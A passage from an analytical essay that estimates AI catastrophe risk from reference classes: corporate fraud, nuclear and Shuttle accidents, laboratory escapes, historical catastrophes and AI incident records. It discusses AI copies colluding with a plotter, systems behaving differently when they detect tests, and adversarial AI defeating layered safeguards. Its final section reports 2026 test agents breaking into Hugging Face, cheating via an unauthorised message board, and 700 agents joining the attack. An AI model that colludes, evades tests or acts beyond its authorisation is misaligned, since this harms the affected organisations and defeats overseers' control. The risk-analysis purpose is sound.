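Real employees often keep quiet, though. Volkswagen's scheme lasted about a decade, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*, and outside researchers raised the first serious questions. Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, paid some of his staff lavishly to keep them quiet, and they stole from him as well. Dyck and colleagues suggest that hidden fraud is expensive partly because employees and customers who learn of it may leave, demand better terms or take advantage of it themselves.

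People's willingness to go along with wrongdoing probably depends on the harm. An engineer who would help a car cheat on an emissions test might refuse to help poison a city where her family lived. That would explain why fraud is common and catastrophe rare, and this reluctance would be the most important restraint to lose if AI systems replaced human workers. AI systems have no families to protect, though they may refuse harmful requests if developers train them to. However, copies of one model would tend to agree or refuse together, so a plotter who got one copy to help could probably get them all to help.

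Companies also depend on customers and workers. A company that killed or impoverished most people would have few people left to buy its products or run its factories. As with the conquerors, this reason for restraint would apply to an AI system only while it needed people.

Some restraints would be tighter on AI than on companies. A company has legal rights to own property, sign contracts and sue. Grace points out that AI systems may have none of these rights, and that their owners may keep what they earn. She also thinks people would hesitate to give important jobs to systems whose values they can't verify. These restraints last only as long as people maintain them, and owners who profit from giving an AI more authority will be tempted to relax them.

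The main new safeguard is inspection. Investigators can read a company's emails but can't read its managers' thoughts, and Volkswagen employees kept deleting files even after the company had confessed. A developer can record what an AI model writes and everything that happens inside it as it works, and store the record where the model can't reach it. The developer can also rerun the model with one detail changed, for example to see whether it behaves differently when nothing suggests it is being tested.

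Recording a model's internal activity is much easier than understanding it, because researchers can interpret only some of the enormous quantity of numbers recorded. Volkswagen's cheating software was in every affected car, and ordinary program code is far easier to read than a neural network, but the first evidence of the cheating still came from measuring the cars' exhaust.

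## Accidents in nuclear power, spaceflight and pathogen laboratories

Unlike Volkswagen's knowing violation of the rules, reactor meltdowns, spacecraft losses and laboratory infections have mostly happened while everyone involved was trying to prevent them. These accidents are useful to an AI forecaster for a different reason from the earlier classes. Engineers and managers estimated failure rates for reactors and the Space Shuttle with little or no experience to go on, and we can compare those estimates with what happened later.

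### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and if cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and may melt. Engineers call this core damage and measure its frequency per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. To estimate that frequency, they use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and work out which further failures would have to follow for core damage to occur. They multiply the probabilities along each sequence, then add the results.

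Assuming that failures are independent can make the estimated probability of an accident far too low. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) describes a 1966 calculation by General Electric that its reactors had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophic failure. The company assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years, and multiplied the three probabilities (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Raju's counterexample is the Fukushima plant in Japan, where a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once in March 2011. If each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of 12 failing would be about 1 in 85 billion.

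Modern assessments are much more careful. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes an assessment of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland that covers more than 200 initiating events, including earthquakes and a solar storm, and 350 groups of components that could fail together. But nobody can prove that such a list is complete. About 30% of the significant near misses at American reactors between 2000 and 2010 followed sequences missing from the regulator's models.

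### Predicted and observed core accidents

The first systematic assessment of reactor accident risk was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. It estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Critics attacked the study at once, and in 1978 the NRC said it did not regard the study's numerical estimates of overall risk as reliable.

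Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, compared the prediction with the accident record. They counted core melts in reactors that generated power, excluding military and experimental ones, and found four by the end of 2011: one in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima. Raju used a longer list that includes partial meltdowns in France and East Germany.

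| Count | Core accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as three accidents | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |

Core accidents have been five to ten times as frequent as predicted in the 1975 study. Four accidents is a small sample, but the predicted rate of 1 in 20,000 still lies outside Rose and Sweeting's 95% interval, which runs from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. If the predicted rate had been correct, the expected number of core melts would have been 0.74, and the chance of four or more would have been under 1%.

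Whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three depends on what is being estimated. Raju counts three because all three melted reactors contributed operating years to the denominator, which is right for estimating the average rate per reactor. Rose and Sweeting count one because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, which is better for estimating how often the world will have a nuclear disaster. The same choice arises when counting failures among copies of an AI model that share a flaw.

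Raju also considers vendors' claims about newer designs. Westinghouse estimates that its AP1000 reactor would suffer core damage about 5 times per 10 million reactor-years, roughly a thousandth of the rate in Raju's longest count. Raju calculates that rates this low are almost impossible to reconcile with the historical record, even if safety standards improved greatly over time. This is a strong argument against using such figures for the reactors that produced the record, but a weaker one against a claim about a new design, because that design has very few operating years of its own.

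### Whether reactors became safer

The NRC's staff replied to such comparisons in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). Dividing the world's reactor accidents by its reactor-years treats all plants as interchangeable, and a plant in 1970 as equivalent to the same plant today. But plants differ in design, site and regulation, and their operators have changed them many times, often in response to an accident.

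The United States has had one core-damage accident in a power reactor of the usual type, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues calculate that this is compatible with any rate between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year. Recent assessments of American plants average about 1 in 20,000, which is within that range. At that rate, the chance of at least one such accident in the American record would have been about 17%, so the record can't show whether the assessments are right.

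Near misses provide more data than accidents. If a pump fails at a plant where one further failure, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, would have damaged the core, an analyst can count this as a thousandth of an accident, add up all such fractions, and divide by the reactor-years. Using this method, Wheatley and colleagues found that the American rate of core damage fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They cite an NRC estimate of about 1 in 430 per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979, 46 times the figure the Reactor Safety Study gave in the middle of that period. They put the recent rate below 1 in 10,000 and possibly as low as 1 in 100,000.

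This is the best evidence that reactors became safer. The NRC similarly reports that significant events at American reactors have averaged almost zero a year for more than 25 years. But the probability attached to each near miss comes from a risk assessment, so the method partly relies on the models it is supposed to check. Wheatley and his co-authors also acknowledge that it may not fully capture rare accidents that, like Fukushima, are more severe than a plant's designers planned for.

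Counts of smaller accidents show slower learning. Rose and Sweeting analysed two lists separately because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no historical record. On a list of 99 accidents by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the yearly rate per reactor fell from 0.010 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, while total operating experience grew more than 150-fold. On a list of 16 from the Guardian newspaper, they found no significant learning. Neither list is a random sample. Sovacool's includes 54 accidents in the United States, compared with about 15 expected from the rate in other countries. The difference might reflect either worse safety or better reporting.

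### Fewer accidents, larger disasters

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 nuclear accidents and valued the damage in dollars, counting each death as $6 million. Accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl, and then levelled off at 2 or 3 per 1,000 reactors a year. A later version of the study, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley et al.), puts the worldwide total at 1 to 1.4 a year.

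The size of the damage changed too. Among accidents above the $20 million threshold, the median cost was $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards, but the largest accidents became much larger relative to the rest. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174. Since 1980 the costs have roughly followed a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than x million dollars is

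(20 ÷ x)^0.55.

The probability that an accident exceeds a given cost therefore falls by a factor of only about 3.5 for each tenfold increase in that cost. About 28% of these accidents cost more than $200 million, 8% more than $2 billion and 2% more than $20 billion. If the formula held for arbitrarily large costs, the average cost would be infinite.

The four largest releases of radiation don't fit even this kind of distribution. They form a separate cluster, which the study calls "dragon kings", perhaps because an accident that passes a certain point sets off a cascade that operators can't control. The study estimates a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, but describes the uncertainty as tremendous. Part of the fall in the median may come from better reporting of small accidents, and the evidence on the largest accidents comes from only a few cases.

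If the pattern is real, the industry learned to prevent moderate accidents but did little about the worst ones. Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, attribute 95% of the risk to causes outside the plant and calculate that designs addressing these causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years worldwide.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these "normal accidents" and said they occur where parts interact in ways nobody anticipates and are so tightly connected that a failure spreads before anyone can understand it. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. Rose and Sweeting, in *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), say that their results support Perrow's theory. The results show that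 major accidents were more frequent than expected, but a poorly run system that could be made safe would also have accidents. A hundredfold fall in the American accident rate, if it happened, would suggest that good management matters a lot, though Perrow could reply that the rate is still above zero.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke apart after launch on the 25th flight, in 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on the 113th, in 2003. Both crews died. The observed rate is one loss in about 68 flights.

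According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), NASA's managers told the commission investigating the Challenger disaster that they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch. When the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one. The chance of two or more losses in the Shuttle's 135 flights would have been about 1 in a million at the managers' figure and 39% at the engineers' figure.

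The managers had access to the engineers' knowledge. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets, had warned six months before the Challenger launch that the seals could fail and kill the crew. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first agreed, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected.

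Hot gas had damaged seals on several Shuttle missions before Challenger, and because those missions returned safely, the damage came to look tolerable. The same happened with foam insulation, which had broken off and hit the Shuttle on many flights without destroying it before a strike fatally damaged Columbia. These successes were weak evidence of safety, because a fault that destroys one flight in 50 usually destroys none of the first 20.

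The Space Shuttle programme lost one vehicle in its first 25 flights and one in the next 110. This is weak evidence of learning, because two losses spread at random over 135 flights would include at least one in the first 25 about a third of the time. Clearer evidence comes from a NASA reassessment near the end of the programme, which put the risk of loss at roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and 1 in 90 for the last. If the early figure is right, NASA had only about an 8% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss (0.9^24), so the record understates how dangerous the early Shuttle was.

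### Laboratory infections and escapes

For a laboratory accident to cause a disaster, a pathogen must escape its container, infect someone, spread to other people and keep spreading. Far fewer accidents reach each stage than the one before. American laboratories licensed to handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins reported 639 releases between 2004 and 2010. These led to 11 known staff infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. Roughly 10,000 people had approved access each year, so the rate was about 160 infections per million person-years. That is over 400 times the rate of known spying among Americans with security clearances since 1990, but an infection usually does much less harm than a leaked secret, and most infected workers weren't trying to do anything wrong.

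Laboratory infections rarely spread beyond the laboratory, but some have. After the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, at least four workers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing within about eight months. One of the Beijing infections led to seven further cases, including one death. One in four is a poor estimate of how often such infections spread, because mild infections that spread to nobody may have gone unnoticed. The sequence is also evidence of slow learning, since the infection in Singapore did not prevent those in Taipei and Beijing.

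Several other cases are less certain or involved something other than ordinary research.

- In 1977 an influenza virus that closely resembled strains from around 1950 reappeared and spread worldwide. Many virologists think that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but nobody has established which.
- In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, died of the disease after infecting her mother. An official inquiry blamed the laboratory's ventilation, but investigators never settled how the virus reached her.
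- In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so the outbreak ended.
- Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the Covid-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident or with infected animals.

Laboratories have caused zero, one or two pandemics, depending on how one judges the origins of the 1977 flu and Covid-19. The estimated rate of such pandemics depends far more on whether a forecaster counts these disputed cases than on the exact number of laboratory-years.

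Predictions have diverged even more. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, estimated a 0.01 to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory experiments on a virulent, transmissible influenza virus. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such experiments, put onward spread from his own laboratory at less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby based theirs on recorded infections in other laboratories, while Fouchier applied a series of large reductions for his laboratory's extra precautions. Multiplying such reductions is safe only if the precautions fail independently, as General Electric assumed its subsystems did.

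### How far the early estimates missed

Reactors and the Shuttle allow a direct comparison between early estimates and experience.

| Early estimate | Predicted | Observed | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric, 1966, catastrophic reactor failure | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 1,900 | about 270 to 525 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975, core melt | 1 in 20,000 a year | 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 1,900 | about 5 to 10 |
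| NASA managers, loss of a Shuttle | 1 in 100,000 flights | 1 in 68 | about 1,500 |
| NASA engineers, loss of a Shuttle | 1 in 100 flights | 1 in 68 | about 1.5 |

General Electric may have meant something worse than core damage, so the first ratio could be too large. The estimates were too low in every row, but by very different amounts. The shuttle engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was close to the observed rate of 1 in 68, and two losses in 135 flights are too few to tell those rates apart. The largest error came from NASA's managers, who also had to keep to a launch schedule.

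Experts sometimes overestimate risks, however. Siu and colleagues note that early assessments relied on expert judgement for the frequency of initiating events, and that these estimates turned out to be too high. Yet, at least in 1975, analysts underestimated the total risk, which suggests that they missed some combinations of faults or treated related faults as independent.

The cases are also selected on the outcome. Commissions of inquiry investigate technologies that have failed, and few people check an estimate that proved too pessimistic. The comparison should also include inventions that never caused the disaster people feared, which would shift the average error toward overestimating the risk.

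A forecaster can allow for these errors without knowing their exact size by estimating the chance that the calculation itself is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster would be 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. This is a hundred times the analysis's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

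This correction matters most for very small probabilities. If an AI developer calculated that its safeguards would fail once in a million years, the history of reactors and the Shuttle would be a good reason to expect a much higher rate. That history does not justify multiplying every estimate of AI risk by ten. Someone who puts the probability at 20% probably did not get that figure by multiplying small failure rates, and multiplying it by ten would give a probability above 100%.

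### What the accident rates measure

These are rates of unintended failure by equipment or staff, and the damage was limited. None of the 174 nuclear accidents threatened human survival, and most laboratory infections harmed only the infected person. The formula for nuclear costs can't be reliably extended to much larger disasters. It gives a chance of about 1 in 5,000 that an accident costs more than $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly economic output, though no reactor could plausibly do that much damage. The formula describes past accidents reasonably well but doesn't account for the physical limits on what a reactor can destroy.

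Product recalls involve even milder failures. Freitas-Groff estimates that 2.29% of products have a serious defect, a weighted average of rates that range from almost zero to 58.5%, but accepts that such defects are probably quite different from misalignment.

An accident rate would underestimate the risk from an AI system that tried to defeat its safeguards because, unlike a tsunami, such a system could look for weaknesses that the engineers had missed. Published ranges for core damage frequency leave out security scenarios, such as deliberate attacks, which Siu and his co-authors treat as outside the scope of the assessments. Suppose an AI system has three safeguards, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If they fail by accident and independently, all three fail together one time in a million. If a system that gets past the first safeguard has an even chance of getting past each of the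 others, the probability is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 400.

The accident rate could instead be too high for AI if developers can find faults before they do harm. NASA flew astronauts on the Shuttle's first mission, and the nuclear industry does not test full-sized power reactors by melting down hundreds of them. A developer can put an AI system through thousands of simulated emergencies and repeat them after every correction. If this exposed nine in ten of the dangerous faults that would otherwise appear in use, the rate would fall tenfold. The gain would disappear if the system behaved differently when it detected a test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

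The nuclear and space industries also learned from disasters in a way that might not be possible with AI. American reactors improved after Three Mile Island, and NASA redesigned the Shuttle's seals after Challenger, because people could still investigate each disaster and change the design. They could do the same after an AI accident they were able to contain, but not after a takeover. Developers would therefore have to learn from near misses and recognise them as such at the time. Before Challenger, NASA had seen damaged seals on several flights but counted those flights as successes.

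## Feared inventions and the historical rate of mass catastrophe

Unlike reactor meltdowns and the two Space Shuttle losses, human extinction has no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Forecasters have instead counted inventions that might have seemed world-ending and weren't, collected estimates for known threats such as asteroids, and measured how often something kills a large share of humanity. These reference classes give some of the lowest estimates in the debate about AI risk, but many of those estimates depend heavily on the forecaster's prior assumptions.

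### Estimating a rate from zero events

If nine inventions frightened people and none ended the world, the observed rate of 0 in 9 would not show that the tenth is safe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly warns doctors not to conclude that a drug has no side effects just because nobody in a trial had any.

The usual solution is to start with a prior and adjust it using the record. A Beta(a, b) prior treats the unknown rate as if the forecaster had already seen a events and b non-events. After s events in n trials, the estimate is

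(s + a) ÷ (n + a + b).

Freitas-Groff uses Beta(0.5, 0.5), which statisticians call the Jeffreys prior. It adds half an imaginary event and half an imaginary non-event, so if there have been no real events the estimate is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1), or

1 ÷ (2n + 2).

With no trials at all the formula gives 50%, and each harmless invention lowers it.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. According to *A Natural Law of Succession*, he counted 1,826,213 days on which the sun had risen and put the chance that it would fail to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. Laplace pointed out that this estimate leaves out what astronomers know about the solar system. The formula also leaves out everything we know about how a particular invention works.

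Using the Jeffreys prior would halve Laplace's estimate of the chance that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow, even after 5,000 years of sunrises. The choice of prior matters less as a record gets longer if the record contains some events. But if it contains none, the estimate for a long record is roughly a ÷ n, where a is the number of imaginary events the prior adds and n is the number of observations, so halving a roughly halves the estimate however long the record is.

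### Counting feared inventions

Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could come up with a story of how they would risk something like extinction. He counted these in several ways, and the table gives the estimate for each count under three priors. The counts of about 7 and 81 are inferred from his percentages.

| What he counted | n | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.5, 0.5), his choice | Beta(0.01, 9.99) |
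|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past inventions, assuming the same share seemed threatening as among today's emerging technologies | about 7 | 11% | 6.3% | 0.06% |
| Distinct categories of threatening invention | 9 | 9% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Individual threatening inventions | about 81 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

The highest figure is about a thousand times the lowest, although every cell uses the same fact, that no invention has caused human extinction. Counting individual inventions instead of categories divides the estimate by about eight. Neither count is clearly right, because there is no natural way to decide whether, say, two kinds of bomb are one feared invention or two.

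The prior in the last column, Beta(0.01, 9.99), has an average of 0.1% but puts nearly all its weight on rates far below that. A forecaster who chose it to express "about one in a thousand" would therefore be assuming something much more optimistic. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) tested this prior and found that, when the true rate was exactly 0.1%, the resulting intervals contained it only about 10% of the time.

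Freitas-Groff also gives an upper bound, which is the rate that would have had only a 1% chance of producing such a clean record:

1 − 0.01^(1/n).

For nine categories the bound is 40%, because 0.6 multiplied by itself nine times is about 0.01. The bound is 48.7% for the shortest list and 5.5% for the longest. Drug regulators use a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of n patients had a side effect and n is above 30, the rule puts the 95% upper limit on the side effect's rate at about 3 ÷ n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a side effect not seen in the trials look more common than it is.

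The 40% needs the same caution, since a single trial with a good outcome would give a bound of 99%. Lowering the bound takes a very long record. The stopping rule in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) requires 299 consecutive trials without an event to conclude, at the 95% level, that a rate is below 1%. Even if the true rate were 0.5%, a run that long would happen only about 22% of the time.

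Freitas-Groff's estimate for categories of invention hardly depends on the length of the period. It is 4.5% for the first ten years after an invention and 5% for the first fifty. If the danger built up steadily, the ten-year figure would be about a fifth of the fifty-year one. The figures differ only because he counts ten categories for the shorter period and nine for the longer, presumably because some inventions are less than fifty years old.

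He expects all these extinction estimates to be too high because they start from 50% and ignore that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years. He suggests treating them as something like an upper bound.

The choice of prior affects an estimate less when the event has sometimes happened. Freitas-Groff also estimates how often an invention transforms the world as much as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. He gets 17.8% for inventions that could have looked transformative beforehand and 1.3% for historic inventions in general. He uses these figures as priors for AI takeover, although an invention can transform the world without people losing control.

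### Known extinction threats

Freitas-Groff's lowest extinction figures come from threats that scientists can model. He took many of them from *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and left out estimates based only on intuition. The table shows some of his yearly figures and the fifty-year risk each implies.

| Threat | Yearly chance | Over fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism | 1 in 89,000 | 0.056% |
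| Biological attack in war | 1 in 380,000 | 0.013% |
| Synthetic biology | 1 in 1 million | 0.005% |
| Asteroid wider than 10 km, average century | 1 in 1.5 million | 0.003% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 2 million | 0.0025% |
| Supernova that badly damages the ozone layer, average century | 1 in 5 million | 0.001% |
| Asteroid wider than 10 km, this century | 1 in 150 million | 0.00003% |

The rows don't all measure the same event. The figures for synthetic biology and nuclear war include a permanent collapse of civilisation. The asteroid rows give the chance of an impact large enough to threaten mass extinction, which some people might survive.

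The maximum for the class is 0.056%, about a ninetieth of the 5% for feared inventions. It is the least secure figure in the table. It assumes one bioterrorist attack a year and extends a curve describing the death tolls of past attacks to eight billion deaths. No attack has killed anywhere near that many people, and the data do not show that the curve continues that far. The source's estimate also included a downward adjustment based on intuition, which Freitas-Groff removed.

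The two asteroid rows differ by a factor of 100 because astronomers have looked for large asteroids and found none on course to hit the Earth this century. The higher figure is the base rate for an average century, and the lower one takes the search into account. Nobody can do a comparable search for dangerous AI systems that don't yet exist.

Freitas-Groff gives two reasons for including AI in this class. First, the case for AI risk consists mainly of a persuasive argument, as would the case for asteroids or supervolcanoes to a reader who didn't know the historical evidence. Second, extinction is hard to cause by any route, since almost everyone has to die at around the same time. But the class contains only threats that scientists have studied closely enough to quantify, so its rate may be too high for a threat with less evidence behind it.

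### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

Events that kill a large part of humanity have happened, so their rate can be estimated without inventing a prior. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and found 17 events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade. Eleven of them have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

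His working draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists them. Six were famines, three were epidemics and two were the world wars. The Second World War was the deadliest, killing 3.1% of humanity, and most of the others killed between 1.1% and 1.7%. The count depends on the cutoffs. The Great Chinese Famine of 1959 to 1961 falls just short, and the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war that killed about 2.2%, lasted too long to qualify. Many of the death tolls are guesses.

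Steinhardt's rate for events that kill 10% of humanity is 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. He extrapolated it from less deadly events, because nothing since 1500 has come close to that share. The frequency of catastrophes in his data was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so an event ten times as deadly should be a tenth as frequent. Only two events in his list exceeded 10%, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth. Counting those two over the past two thousand years gives about 0.1% a year, which is reasonably close to his rate for data this poor.

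Extending the same line to extinction would be a mistake, because it would give a rate of 0.02% a year, or about 40 expected extinctions in the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. The pattern also fails for smaller catastrophes, since events that kill 0.1% of humanity have occurred less than half as often as it predicts.

The rate of catastrophes may also have changed. Steinhardt thinks the apparent increase in the 1500s and 1900s reflects better records, but the lull since the middle of the twentieth century is real. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts nine famines that killed at least 0.1% of humanity between 1900 and 1950 and only one in the next fifty years. Over the same periods, the number of major wars fell from five to one. Better food production may have made famine permanently rarer, but Steinhardt is less confident that the decline in war will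 last.

These rates cover deaths from all causes, so they measure the background rate that a misaligned AI would add to. They also leave out any takeover in which most people survived.

### What survivors can observe

Humanity's survival of past inventions may be weaker evidence that they were safe than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe an extinction. Imagine 1,000 planets on which people develop nine dangerous inventions. If each invention has a 5% chance of causing extinction, people survive on about 630 planets. If each has a 40% chance, they survive on about ten. In both cases, historians on the surviving planets have the same data, which is that none of the nine inventions caused extinction.

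Some philosophers argue that the historians can learn nothing from their own survival, because anyone in a position to ask must have survived. Others compare the historians to a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him. He could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. If the first view is right, the nine inventions don't count as trials, and the Jeffreys formula gives its starting value of 50%, which is more a reason to distrust the formula than to expect extinction.

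Survivorship bias is most serious for dangers that have existed for a long time. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would leave almost no species like ours alive after 200,000 years, and the few survivors would badly underestimate the risk from their own history. Freitas-Groff points out that nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are too recent for this to matter much. A risk of 0.1% a year since 1945 would have left about 92% of worlds facing it intact. But such a short record rules out little. By the rule of three, 80 years without extinction exclude only yearly rates above about 4%.

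Some evidence avoids most of the problem because it doesn't depend on human survival. Freitas-Groff lists extinction rates based on the lifetimes of other species, which did die out. The rate is 1 in 1 million a year for a typical mammal species, about 1 in 1.7 million for *Homo erectus* and 1 in 200,000 for Neanderthals. The Jeffreys formula gives a rate of about 1 in 400,000 a year for humans, based on 200,000 years of history. The other species' rates are close enough to this to suggest that luck has not hidden a much larger natural risk. The problem is also fairly small for Steinhardt's catastrophes, because 97% of people survived even the worst of his recent ones.

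### Aims, new technology and false alarms

Like accident rates, many of these figures come from dangers that have no aims. An epidemic usually slows as it runs out of people to infect. For this reason, Freitas-Groff thinks known threats probably give too low a rate for AI, and a commenter on his essay worried that such base rates would create a false sense of security. Wars are a partial exception because the people who wage them have aims, but those aims have usually been land, obedience or victory, which don't require killing everyone.

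Technology has also become more powerful. Many of the inventions on a historical list could not have destroyed the world, so counting them as trials makes the rate look too low. If only three feared inventions since 1945 could have done so, the Jeffreys estimate would be 12.5% and the upper bound 78%. Steinhardt considers a related idea, that the number of catastrophes should track economic growth rather than the passage of time. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous 1,900 years, so on this view catastrophes should now be far more frequent. He doesn't see this in the data, though he would like someone to check it more carefully.

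The best reply to these objections is that the false alarms are evidence about how often such fears come true. If each invention that seemed capable of ending the world had a 30% chance of doing so, nine of them would all turn out harmless only about 4% of the time. Observation selection weakens this argument when applied to extinction, but it does much less to explain why no feared invention has caused a smaller disaster, which survivors could have recorded. Steinhardt finds that no new technology has directly caused a catastrophe on his 1% scale, and accepts that this should lower the prior for an AI catastrophe.

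Some feared inventions may also have caused no catastrophe because the fear led people to take precautions. Their good record would then partly reflect those precautions, and it would not carry over to an invention people treated carelessly. Other fears ended because scientists calculated that the feared outcome could not happen, as Manhattan Project scientists did before the first nuclear test, when they worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

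The false alarms are also mainly evidence about new technology in general. Steinhardt argues that AI also belongs in a narrower reference class, because it can copy itself, as a pathogen does, and might coordinate in groups far larger than people can manage. Epidemics and organised groups of people caused most of the worst disasters on his list, and few earlier inventions shared either property. From his historical data, he estimates a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points because of these two properties, a figure based on his own judgement.

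## The record of AI systems themselves

The rates so far come from things other than AI systems, apart from a few estimates of how AI systems might differ. But AI systems have been causing smaller harms for decades, and in 2026 developers began to report that their systems had attacked real organisations without permission. The record of these harms is the closest reference class because it consists of cases involving AI systems, but nothing in it comes near the events that forecasters worry about most.

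### Extrapolating from the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, with cases going back to 1982. In 2023 Freitas-Groff used it to estimate the chance that AI kills eight billion people. He assumed that future systems would resemble existing ones, fitted curves to the number of victims in recorded incidents, and extended them to the whole population. He had little data, since by his count AI systems had killed people in a few dozen incidents at most, and more plausibly in fewer than ten.

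The table gives the yearly chance of eight billion victims for each type of curve and each way of counting.

| Victims counted | Normal | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed directly | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Killed directly or indirectly | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Killed or repressed | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 1 in 9,600 |

A normal curve falls so steeply that anything far above the average is practically impossible. A Pareto curve, the type that roughly fits the cost of nuclear accidents, always gives some probability to eight billion deaths. We can't tell from a handful of small accidents which curve holds at that size. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and Freitas-Groff repeats this warning beside every estimate. The estimates also include the absurd result that AI is more likely to kill everyone in a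 single year than all the AI companies since 1982 put together, which he calls a fluke of the fit.

His summary gives 0.104% as the highest estimate for fifty years, but that is the risk over ten years at the highest yearly rate. The fifty-year risk at that rate would be about 0.5%. The error hardly matters, since he considers the class uninformative about extinction.

He also counted "critical" incidents, which killed many people or seriously disrupted national or global interests, or came close to doing either. About 0.03% of AI companies since 1982 have had one, compared with 11% of the major companies. The rate therefore differs more than 300-fold depending on which companies are counted, and a critical incident is still far less severe than extinction.

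To estimate the chance of takeover, he used the share of the economy that AI might automate, up to 69% within fifty years of superhuman AI. That figure is weak evidence about misalignment, because a firm that automates its accounts still decides how to spend its money.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for six days and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt (2026), the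 Redwood investigator, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack.

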